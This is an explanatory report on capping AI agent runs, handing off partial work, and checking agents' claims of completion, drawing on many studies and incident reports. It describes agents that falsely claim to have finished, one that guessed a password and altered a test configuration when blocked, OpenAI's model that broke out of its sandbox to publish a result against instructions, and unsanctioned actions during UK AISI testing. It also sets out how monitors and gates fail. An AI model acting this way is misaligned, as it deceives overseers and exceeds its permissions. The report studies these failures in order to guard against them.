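| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% |

Every model did better with the structured record than with an equally long piece of transcript, and better still with the full history. GPT-5.4 was also tested with a prose summary and scored 42.8%, slightly worse than with the piece of transcript. Part of that gap arose because the length limit cut off 284 summaries. On conversation and order tasks with complete summaries, GPT-5.4 still met 3.0 percentage points more of the criteria with the structured record than with the summary.

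Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 passed 58% of the tasks. When Li and colleagues gave it the correct current state, it passed 85.3%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in working out the current state from a log, so a good handoff includes that state.

The advantage of structure depends on how the runs are scored, though. Li and colleagues rescored them, also requiring the receiver to repeat the order's status in a particular field. GPT-5.4 still scored 6.1 points higher with the structured record, but the other five models now scored 3.9 to 9.9 points lower with it. Most of those losses could be due to chance, but they suggest that a fixed record helps with the facts it has room for and can hurt with others.

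Test results were among the facts that receivers often got wrong. On the coding reports, they gave the earlier test observations correctly only 12.6% of the time from the transcript and 38.9% from the structured record. With either source, they were right about whether the tests had passed in about two thirds of cases. A harness that copies the command and result directly from its log would avoid this problem.

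A clear record doesn't guarantee that the successor will act on it. In 19 order tasks, both the structured record and the transcript showed that the address change was complete. Two of the 114 continuations with structured records still made the change again, and none did with the transcript. If an action must not happen twice, the harness should block the repeat rather than rely on the successor to avoid it.

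The 300 coding runs tested only whether a receiver could find the relevant code after the first agent was stopped at ten tool calls. Structured records kept 93.0% of the relevant file paths that the first agent had seen, while the end of the transcript kept 12.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini did best at finding the code, but GPT-5.4 did best at continuing the work. Operators should therefore test a model on the kind of work that remains before choosing it to take over capped runs.

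### What happens when the next worker is a person

The main limitation of both studies is that the workers taking over are agents. No published study appears to have timed people finishing an agent's capped run after receiving different types of handoff. The closest evidence is about people who corrected finished work or watched an agent as it ran.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) provides the closest evidence from coding. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reviewed 15 code changes that an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had submitted to two open-source projects. None was ready to use. Reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one, compared with 1.3 hours for the original human work. The estimate for the four changes that passed the tests averaged 26 minutes, which implies an average of about 48 minutes for the other 11.

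METR acknowledges that these estimates are rough. The reviewers also had the human solution to refer to, so their figures probably leave out much of the time a real successor would spend working out what was wrong. The agent had submitted this work as finished, whereas a capped run might stop with less done, but it might also stop before the agent adds code that makes a mistake harder to find.

In a randomised trial reported in *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers took over code that other people had written with or without AI assistants. The trial found no reliable difference in how efficiently they could develop the two kinds of code further. That is mildly reassuring about AI-assisted code in general, but a person had guided the work and brought it to a sensible stopping point.

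In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working alongside a web agent in 400 runs. On standard tasks, the agent averaged 7.1 steps and 93 seconds, and the person averaged 1.6 steps and 24 seconds. Some users typically stepped in late and finished the task themselves. But they had watched the agent work and needed no handoff, and the 24 seconds apparently exclude the time spent watching, so someone who opens a stopped run the next morning would need longer.

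Full takeovers may be rare in practice, which would help explain the lack of data. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people who had worked with agents to recall the most serious difficulty in each task. In the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, they most often responded by adding context (35.2%) or by diagnosing the problem and changing the method (34.7%). They edited part of the work themselves in 3.2% of tasks and took it over in 0.7%, or about four tasks. If that is typical, a handoff should make it easy to send the work back to the agent with a correction. The uncertainty and next-action fields also help with that.

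Some of the agent results should still apply to people. Neither a person nor an agent can tell from the files that an edit was made and then undone, and an exact test command saves both of them a search. The percentages don't apply to people, because a maintainer who knows the code may need much less explanation than an agent that has never seen it. The raw trace was often the best handoff for agents, but it would be a poor one for most people. It is 87,000 characters long, or about 15,000 words, and the longest prompt was more than five times that length. A person would probably be better off with the structured notes and a link to the log.

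Ordinary work could produce better data if software recorded handoffs consistently. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a format that logs each handoff as an event and each human correction as a list of changes with a reason. The paper is a company's working draft and is not evidence that such handoffs save time.

### When partial work costs more than it saves

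A partial result has negative value when the recipient would have been better off without it. Let H be the time the recipient needs to do the whole task alone, F the time to finish from usable partial work, and U the time to understand and check that work. With probability p the recipient has to throw it away, spend D undoing it and start again. With probability s a fault slips through and later costs c. The partial result then loses time on average if

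U + p·D + s·c > (1 − p)·(H − F).

The left side is the cost of inheriting the work, and the right side is the time it is expected to save.

METR's estimates give H = 78 minutes and, for a change that passes its tests, F = 26 minutes. Suppose checking takes 20 minutes and catches every fault, and undoing the change takes 10. The partial work is then worth having if the recipient has to discard it less than 52% of the time. For a change that fails its tests, with F = 48 minutes, the limit falls to 25%.

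Undoing code changes is usually easy, because version control can restore the original files with one command. Someone who receives a hopeless patch loses little more than the time spent checking it, which is almost none if the patch is obviously hopeless. A half-moved customer database is much harder to restore, because staff may have added records to both systems since the run stopped. A harness can limit the damage by saving the starting state before the agent changes anything, but restoring that state won't undo actions such as sending an email.

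Unnoticed mistakes are the larger danger. For *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six desktop agents and located the decisive mistake in each. Half of these mistakes took at least 17 steps to become evident. In one run, the user asked for his usual order from a restaurant. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3, carried on, and wrongly reported success at step 43. If a cap had stopped the agent between those steps, the next worker could have received an order that looked nearly complete but was wrong from the start.

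Hu and colleagues then had agents take over at various points up to 25 steps after the mistake, without warning them about it. At best, the agents noticed the error 44.0% of the time and completed 25.5% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. One of the models, Kimi-K3, noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs, although it solved 66.9% of a set of shorter tasks from a clean start. The tasks differ, so these numbers don't show how much a fresh start would have helped, but they make one a reasonable choice when the early steps are doubtful and easy to repeat.

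In the ten *Handoff Debt* cases where the first agent had broken working code, Gemma and Devstral each repaired none from the files alone and four with the raw trace. The study didn't test a successor starting from the original code, so it can't show whether the damaged repository was a worse starting point.

An overconfident handoff makes undetected faults more likely because the recipient checks less. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with an AI reviewer that normally checked nine figures in each AI-written business brief. When the prompt understated the writer's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong one got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. If each missed error took ten hours to fix, that would add an average of 135 minutes per brief, more than the paper's assumed 90 minutes for a person to write one. People may not react as strongly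 as this reviewer, but a note that lists only completed work gives them the same reason to check less.

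## Whether an agent reports its unfinished work accurately

A handoff note can mislead by leaving out what remains or by calling unfinished work complete. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied when coding agents stop and what they write to the person who takes over. They took 102 solvable software repairs and introduced twelve kinds of obstacle:

- Six persistent barriers, such as a read-only source folder, require outside help.
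- Three obstacles prevent testing but still allow a repair, so the agent should save its work and report that it is untested.
- Two temporary faults clear after one or two failed calls, so the agent should retry.
- In one condition the bug is already gone, and the agent should say so.

Eight models attempted the tasks in 19,371 runs, each capped at 80 steps. Each model worked once with basic tools and once with an extra tool that ends the run and sends a person a ticket describing the obstacle and the help needed. Even with only the basic tools, an agent could finish honestly by marking its work unverified.

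### Agents that know they are stuck

A set of rules marked the step at which each agent had seen enough to know it needed help. With a locked source folder, for example, the agent reached that step once an edit had been refused and it had then either seen that the folder belonged to the administrator or been refused a change to the permissions.

Agents facing persistent barriers reached this point in 98.6% of runs with the basic tools, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and a third of the runs reached the cap. With the ticket tool, the average fell to 17.5 further calls, and only 6.6% of the runs reached the cap.

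| Model | Capped, basic tools | Capped, with ticket tool | Sent a ticket | Tickets rated sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% | 59.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
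| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 86.9% |

The smaller Qwen model rarely sent a ticket, but with the basic tools it ended 96.5% of these runs by marking its work unverified, so its low ticket rate doesn't mean it hid the problem.

An agent that kept working after it had enough evidence that it was blocked could do harm as well as waste steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 13 that it couldn't edit the source code. At step 69 it tried to guess a password, and at step 74 it altered a test configuration file so that the tests would run substitute code. It reached the cap at step 80. With the ticket tool, the same model asked for help on the same task at step 43. Across all models, the share of runs with an unsafe request after the evidence point fell from 3.89% to 0.68% with the tool, partly because shorter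 runs leave less time to make one.

The tool also led to a few premature handoffs. In ten of 816 runs with a temporary fault in the execution service, the agent sent a ticket even though the service would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of the ten came from GPT-5.6 Terra, and none of them delivered any code.

### What the tickets left out

GPT-5.6 Terra also rated the tickets for persistent barriers. It received the task and the ticket, but not the run or the name of the model that wrote the ticket. It scored how fully each ticket described the obstacle, the agent's progress, the help requested and the condition for resuming work. It separately judged whether the recipient could act on the ticket.

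Of 3,149 tickets, 74.1% were sufficient and none were insufficient. The other 25.9% were partial, meaning that the recipient would need important clarification. Nearly all tickets fully described the obstacle (99.7%), the request (all but one ticket) and the condition for resuming (99.6%). But 35.7% described the agent's progress incompletely, where a complete account had to cover the finished work, the remaining work and whether the agent had tested its work. These included 793 of the 815 partial tickets.

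The form may explain much of this gap. Its seven fields cover the type of problem, a summary, the evidence, attempted remedies, the cause, the requested action and the condition for resuming. None is specifically for work the agent has completed. Chen and colleagues recommend asking for saved changes, unfinished work and test status, similar to what the structured notes in *Handoff Debt* record.

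Terra gave its own tickets the highest ratings, and it could have favored its own style even with the author's name hidden. Nobody measured whether people would agree with its ratings.

More importantly, the ratings measure how informative a ticket is, not whether it is true, so a ticket with the false statement "fix saved and tested" could receive full marks for progress. The researchers had the judge check the tickets against the logs, but they left those results out because some checks were faulty. For instance, after the execution service had failed, the judge sometimes cited an earlier successful command as proof that the service was still available.

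The agents' claims to have verified their work are just as uncertain. Excluding runs with temporary faults, agents made this claim in 5,674 runs. The researchers' audit supported 37 of the claims, contradicted 17 and left the rest unresolved.

A follow-up experiment with Qwen3-Coder 30B gives some evidence about accuracy. When the log suggested the agent was stuck, the harness reminded it to consider the remaining work and offered a ticket with the recorded errors and attempted remedies already filled in. Over 510 runs, the number of tickets rose from 83 to 217. The number with a supported diagnosis and contents faithful to the log, a strict standard, rose from 0 to 108. The experiment tested the reminder and the prefilled ticket together, so it can't show which helped more.

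After each ticket, a script removed the obstacle and the agent continued with its remaining steps. The share of bugs repaired rose from 7.6% to 21.8%, so earlier requests for help were useful, but half of the tickets still did not meet the strict standard.

### Patient cases closed too soon

In the obstacle study, many agents worked for too long. Stopping too early is the more common failure in *BABA-Bench*, which has 47 simulated cases based on the work of patient advocates. In one case, a woman's walker is broken beyond repair. The agent has to find out how her insurance covers a replacement, get a prescription, find a supplier and confirm that the new walker arrives. Its instructions include a warning not to stop once it has found equipment or started a request.

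Fourteen models attempted every case three times, with a cap of 150 actions and a running count of how many remained. Of 1,974 runs, 1,053 missed at least one required outcome. Of these, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished, and 219 had reached the cap. The paper doesn't explain the other 90, but a separate limit of 300 model responses may have ended some of them.

The agents that stopped early had usually done some of the work. Only 3% of the early finishes contained no operation such as placing an order. Of the 834 incomplete runs that ended before the cap, 330 lacked only information (such as confirmation of a delivery), 146 lacked only actions, and 358 lacked both.

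A higher cap would not have helped most of these runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash used 46 actions on average and never reached the cap, but it achieved every required outcome in only 38% of its runs. When given a valid sequence of steps for each case, it did so in 97%. This suggests that it had stopped early because it failed to identify the remaining steps, not because it wouldn't carry them out.

Reviewers who didn't know the model or the outcome also read the agents' closing summaries. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately, so other reviewers resolved their disagreements. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. Claude Opus 5's completion claims were right 88% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 30%. Another 34% of all summaries described some work as complete and some as unfinished.

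The 233 false claims are about 22% of the incomplete runs. Many of the other summaries would have given a careful reader some reason to look further. The table compares two ways of choosing which runs a person should check. In the second row, the 13 runs that the reviewers excluded count as checked.

| Runs that a person checks | Number checked | Incomplete runs found | Incomplete runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
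| Runs that used all 150 actions | 251 | 219 | 834 |
| Runs without a clear completion claim | 1,257 | 820 | 233 |

Checking only the capped runs would miss 79% of the incomplete ones. Reading the summaries would find far more, but someone would have to check five times as many runs and would still miss the 233 most misleading ones. Of the runs that ended before the cap, 48% were incomplete, so finishing early was hardly any evidence of success. Reaching the cap didn't prove failure, since 32 of the 251 capped runs had achieved every required outcome.

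An agent can correctly report that it completed a task but have broken a rule while doing it. Of the 921 runs that achieved all the required outcomes, 254 broke a rule. In one, Claude Opus 5 booked a patient's appointment at a wheelchair clinic and told the clinic that he had consented, when he had consented only to contact with his primary care office. Someone taking over that case would need to know this, but a check of only the final outcomes wouldn't show it.

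### False claims in other kinds of work

Stronger agents may reach their caps less often but still falsely claim to have finished. In *CURA* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, one agent ended 64 of its 71 failed runs by claiming completion and reached the step limit in only six. The paper contrasts this agent with a weaker one that tended to continue until it reached the limit. As agents improve, the number of capped runs could therefore fall much faster than the number of failures.

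The rate of false claims depends heavily on the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs. The agent falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also see and change the device's state, which may have exposed false claims. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that this caused the lower rate.

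Current models still sometimes claim success when they have failed. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that write code to control robots, and three configurations falsely claimed success in 15.0% to 34.2% of their failed attempts. The models tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

Having another model read the transcript is a weak way to catch false reports of success. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts on the customer-service runs. None scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to rate a run as successful when the agent's closing language was confident. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks left out of its training. It could help choose runs for review, but it can't show the reviewer what is missing.

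Judges had similar trouble in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which looked for actions that agents committed to too early. People confirmed 11 cases, and judges at the level of GPT-4.1, an older model, passed 9 to 11 of them.

### Checking the result before accepting "finished"

A completion gate is a check that the harness makes before it accepts an agent's claim to be finished, like the balance check for the expense agent. For a coding agent, the harness can run the tests itself, using a copy that the agent can't change. In the walker case, it could require the patient or the supplier to confirm the delivery.

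Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, built a more general gate for desktop tasks. It works as follows:

1. The agent says it has finished.
2. A separate agent receives the original instruction and access to the computer, but not the first agent's plan or explanation.
3. It finds the file or database that the task was supposed to change and inspects the saved contents.
4. If something is missing, the first agent has to fix it. The gate can send the work back up to three times.

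In one run, this gate found that only 8 of 14 calendar events had been saved, although a complete copy was in the downloads folder. In another, it worked out the status of 40 sales leads from the original sources and found one that came from an outdated record.

The gate was much less reliable overall than these examples suggest. It passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. The agent completed 29 of the 108 tasks perfectly, so even if the gate passed all 29, about 70% of the results it accepted were imperfect. Yang and colleagues say that the gate catches structural faults, such as an unsaved file, but often misses wrong values because it has no correct answer to compare them with. A gate works best where someone can state the required result in advance, such as a balance of zero.

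A harness that can't read the state directly can still check the agent's decision to stop. In *CANDID* (2026), the harness responds to a computer-use agent's proposal to finish by prompting the same model for several alternative next actions. It accepts the finish only if every valid alternative is also to finish. *CANDID* reports that this prevents more premature endings than a majority vote does. The check would presumably still miss an error the model makes consistently, such as mistaking a draft for a sent email.

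Letting the harness decide when to stop can also prevent simpler errors. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compared two stopping rules by replaying 336 sessions. When the ending depended on a progress marker written by the model, 114 sessions ended correctly, 62 ended because the marker was missing, and 8 ended because the model announced completion too soon. When the harness controlled the ending, 164 ended correctly and neither of those errors occurred, though more than half of the sessions still failed for other reasons.

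A check of the actual state can also end a run when the agent has succeeded but hasn't reported it. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 simulated physical tasks but didn't report success in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead.

A gate that checks before the run whether a task is possible needs its own limit. *CURA* tested one that correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and never refused a possible one, but the agent falsely claimed to have completed all seven impossible tasks that got through. The gate also used up its 20-turn limit on 14 tasks and silently treated them as possible. Reporting them as undecided would have been safer.

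A completion gate could also make a stuck agent behave worse. If the harness won't let an agent stop until the tests pass, an agent facing a locked folder may start guessing passwords. The gate should therefore check only claims of completion, and let the agent stop at any time by reporting that the work is unfinished. This combination is inferred from the separate studies, none of which tested it.

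### Reports written because the cap ended the run

The ticket ratings, like most of the incomplete runs in *BABA-Bench*, come from agents that chose to stop. An agent that asks for help has usually identified an obstacle, so it isn't surprising that nearly every ticket named one. An agent interrupted by a cap may not know what is wrong, or may only need more steps.

No published study appears to measure separately the accuracy of reports that agents write because a cap ended the run. Existing studies mostly exclude capped runs or have no report from them to examine. In *Knowing When to Stop*, 1,454 runs with the basic tools and persistent barriers reached the 80-step cap, and the harness ended them without asking for a report. *CodeActionBench* notes that a forced ending leaves the agent's final judgement unknown. Advani studied personal-app tasks in which agents record success or failure,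 but excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded neither.

Reports written when an agent hits its cap could be more honest than those it writes when it chooses to stop, because the agent hasn't decided that it is finished and the harness can notify it that it ran out of steps. They could also be less accurate, because the agent may be in the middle of a change and can no longer check the result. Without evidence on reports written at a cap, an operator has no good reason to apply either the 74.1% or the 32% to them.

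*BABA-Bench* could supply a first estimate of how accurately capped agents report their work, without any new runs. When an agent reaches the cap of 150 actions, the harness stops all other work but still lets it submit a closing summary. The researchers have already labelled these summaries, but they don't report accuracy separately for capped runs. They would need to compare capped and uncapped runs by the same model, because nearly half of the 251 capped runs came from two of the fourteen models, Inkling and Muse Spark 1.2.

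## OpenAI's long-running agents in 2026: what a call limit can contain

A person who doubts an agent's report can check the work, but the check comes too late if the agent has already sent a message or published a file. Each tool call is another chance for such an action, so an operator may want a cap even when there is plenty of money and time. A 2026 case at OpenAI shows how much a cap can prevent.

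### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. The company had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an open problem in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed.

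In one incident, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement. It had been told to post the result only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the competition's instructions ask entrants to submit their code publicly, and the model followed those. The sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, should have prevented this, but after an hour of trying, the model found a weakness in it and published the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

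OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. In a second incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and kept trying after being blocked. OpenAI is concerned that in such cases every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused the model's use, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs. It also gave users a better view of what the agent had done and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm.

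When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is OpenAI's own assessment and includes no counts.

OpenAI doesn't say whether a cap on calls, steps or running time was in force before or after the pause. The only timeout it mentions applied to a single command that the model issued during the replay. The command would have ended every process the model had permission to end on one machine, but it timed out and never executed.

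A cap could have prevented the public submission if it had ended the run within that hour. At 20 seconds a step, an hour is 180 steps, so a cap of 100 would probably have been low enough, while a cap of 500 might not have been. But a cap of 100 would also have ended much of the long research the model was built to do.

### The arithmetic of more calls

The safety argument for a cap is easy to put in numbers. Suppose each call has the same probability *h* of being an unwanted action, whatever happened on the other calls. One call is then harmless with probability 1 − h, and *n* calls are all harmless with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. The chance of at least one unwanted action is

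P(n) = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

The table uses h = 0.001, an invented rate that serves only as an illustration.

| Calls | Chance of at least one unwanted action | Average number of unwanted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 500 | 39.4% | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

Lowering the cap from 500 calls to 50 cuts the chance to about an eighth, but only if the other 450 calls never happen. If the operator lets the agent continue nine times, the job again takes 500 calls and the chance returns to 39.4%, unless someone reviewing the run between stretches notices a problem and steps in.

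The 5,000 calls in the last row could come from one long run or from 100 agents making 50 calls each. An operator with many agents therefore needs a limit on their combined calls as well as a cap on each run. The combined limit protects the company, but it can't prevent an agent from doing harm on its first call.

### Risk is uneven from call to call

Reading a file is rarely dangerous, and paying an invoice can be. If call *i* has its own probability hᵢ, the formula becomes

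P(n) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ),

and the effect of a cap depends on where the risky calls fall. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified nearly a million tool calls made by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 500-call run would contain four irreversible calls on average.

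If those four calls carry all the risk, each would need an 11.8% chance of going wrong to give the same 39.4% over the whole run. A cap of 50 calls removes all of this risk if the four come after the 50th call, but none of it if they come in the first 50. A person who approves or refuses each of the four can address the risk whenever they occur.

The risk per call may also rise as a run goes on, which would strengthen the case for a cap. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Suppose h is 0.0001 for the first 250 calls and 0.0019 for the next 250, which keeps the average at 0.001. A cap at 250 calls would then reduce the total risk from 39.4% to 2.5%, compared with 22.1% if h were constant.

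Being stuck could cause a similar rise, as when the agent couldn't edit a locked source folder and tried to guess a password. The steps a cap removes from a stuck run are among the least likely to finish the task and may be among the most dangerous.

The formula counts all unwanted actions equally, so publishing a result would count the same as opening the wrong file. But a payment agent capped at three calls could do more damage than a search agent capped at 3,000. An operator using the earlier rule for extending a run should therefore multiply the chance of each kind of unwanted action by the harm it would do.

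A call can also contain any number of operations. The command that timed out at OpenAI would have used one call to end many processes, and a script can change thousands of records in one call. Huang, Hua and colleagues found that agents that know their cap tend to merge commands into scripts, so a tight cap may encourage this. An operator who wants to limit database changes should count the changed records and have the database reject changes beyond the limit.

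Finally, the formula leaves out harm from the stop itself, such as an interrupted write that leaves records in pieces.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The formula also assumes that one unwanted action doesn't make another more likely. An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 is a reason to doubt this. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described it as one of a growing number of such disclosures.

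AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. It found no resulting real-world harm. The table is derived from AISI's numbers.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

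If the 19 actions had fallen on the 122 runs at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one, but only ten did. Differences between the models explain only part of this. If Mythos 5's 17 actions had fallen on its 43 runs at random, about 14 runs would have contained at least one, and the chance of nine or fewer would have been less than 1 in 1,000.

That calculation treats the 43 runs as alike, but they differed slightly because AISI used two test environments and some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task appear impossible within the rules. Deciding what counts as one action also takes some judgement. The result is still consistent with AISI's own description, in which the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

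The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left material in public that later agents found and used, so ending its run would not have stopped it from influencing theirs.

When unsanctioned actions cluster in certain runs, an average rate makes trouble look more widespread than it is and understates how much goes wrong in a bad run. An operator who sees one unsanctioned action should expect more from the same run and stop it immediately. If AISI had been able to stop each of the ten runs at its first unsanctioned action, it would have prevented the other nine actions. A cap would have prevented only those that came after the run reached it, and counts per run don't show how many did.

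AISI didn't have that ability at the time. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and its security team noticed them afterwards through general monitoring of network traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, tighter controls on internet access, and checks that each task can be solved as intended, but it doesn't list a lower cap among its lessons.

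A cap might still have helped in runs where the task looked impossible, since AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But some agents broke rules even when they had the instructions they needed, so being stuck can't fully explain the behaviour.

### How long people let agents run

Most everyday agent runs are far shorter than these. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works on a user's message before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

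Based on those figures, a one-hour limit would have ended fewer than one in 1,000 of these stretches of work, so it would have caused ordinary users almost no inconvenience and given them very little protection. The data cover only interactive use, and agents have probably worked for longer stretches since then. Caps matter much more for unattended runs, like those of OpenAI's long-running model.

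People who are present supervise in other ways. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

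A cap could replace only some interruptions. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The harness can't detect from a count of calls that the user knows something the agent doesn't. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and a limit on time or steps could catch many of those.

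Another 7% of interruptions came from users who had enough to continue on their own, and 7% from users who wanted to do the next step, such as testing, themselves. So in about one in seven interruptions, the user chose when to take over a partial result, which isn't possible when a call limit ends the run.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. OpenAI's model, by contrast, kept going where its predecessors would have returned to the user.

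In the data from customers' agents, humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

### Official guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The American agency CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It recommends limiting agents' use of resources, for example with rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows, but doesn't specify a maximum number of steps.

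A rate limit is weaker than a cap on total calls, because an agent limited to ten calls a minute can still make 14,400 in a day. The rate limit does slow the agent down, which gives a person or a monitor more time to notice a problem.

The agencies also describe a scenario in which a small coordination flaw makes several agents replan and pass unclear tasks to each other, and their tool calls multiply until the system is under strain. A combined limit on calls would end this without anyone having to understand the flaw first.

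Resource limits are a small part of the document, though. Most of its advice concerns narrow permissions, monitoring, human approval and the ability to reverse changes. The agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain situations to a person by default. They also want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval, and they advise using agents only for low-risk tasks.

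In the January edition of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends limiting an agent's tools, its freedom to choose its own procedure, and the systems it can affect. The framework sets no maximum number of steps. Its closest measure to a call limit is an alert when an agent makes too many repeated tool calls within a given time. For serious alerts, the organisation might halt the agent until a person has reviewed the case. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that IMDA updated the framework on 20 May with new practices and case studies, including some on multi-agent systems.

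The lack of a number is reasonable, because a single cap for all agents would be too low for a hard browsing task and far too high for an agent that issues refunds. But an organisation could follow either document and still let an agent run without any cap.

### Caps beside other safeguards

A cap lowers risk by reducing the number of calls, while most other safeguards try to reduce the risk of each call. In the illustrative formula, a tenfold cut in either has nearly the same effect. If permissions or monitoring prevented nine of every ten unwanted actions, h would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001, and a 500-call run would have a 4.9% chance of at least one unwanted action. A cap of 50 calls with no other protection gives the same chance, but an agent with 500 calls can still finish a long task.

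The incident with the public submission gives a rough way to compare the safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Effect on the public submission | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on calls | The number of chances | Prevents it if the run ends early enough | Also ends long runs that are going well |
| Permissions | What any call can do | Should have prevented it, but the sandbox had a weakness | A persistent agent needs only one gap |
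| Human approval | Actions that are hard to undo | Prevents it if the request reaches a person who refuses | People start to approve by habit |
| Live monitoring | What a sequence is leading to | Could have paused the run during the hour of attempts | Misses some cases and raises false alarms |

Permissions are the best protection when the operator knows in advance what the agent must never do. An agent that compares suppliers doesn't need to send payments, and if it has no access to the payment system, it can't pay anyone even if it makes 5,000 calls.

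Approval works best for the few actions that are necessary but hard to undo. A person would need 83 minutes to check all 500 calls in a run at ten seconds each. Checking only the four irreversible ones would take 40 seconds, and the person would be more likely to read them. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and recommends keeping each request short and clear.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and benefits from less friction, and its data measure how people supervise agents, not how much harm that supervision prevents. Still, the limits of human attention support its point, at least for long runs, which can require more approvals than a person can consider carefully.

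Monitoring is the only one of the four that can respond to a sequence of harmless-looking steps. But the monitor has to detect the problem, and it can share the blind spots of the people or models that built it. A cap works without detecting the problem, so it also ends runs that have gone wrong in ways nobody expected. That makes it worth keeping as a backstop even when the other safeguards are good.

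An operator can also cap refused actions, which are a more direct sign of danger than the total number of calls. For example, the harness could allow 500 calls but stop the run after five refusals and return it to the user. In OpenAI's case, such a limit would probably have ended the run early in the hour of attempts, much as earlier models had stopped by themselves, without affecting research runs that never met a restriction. It would miss an agent that looks for weaknesses without triggering a refusal, so it can't replace monitoring.

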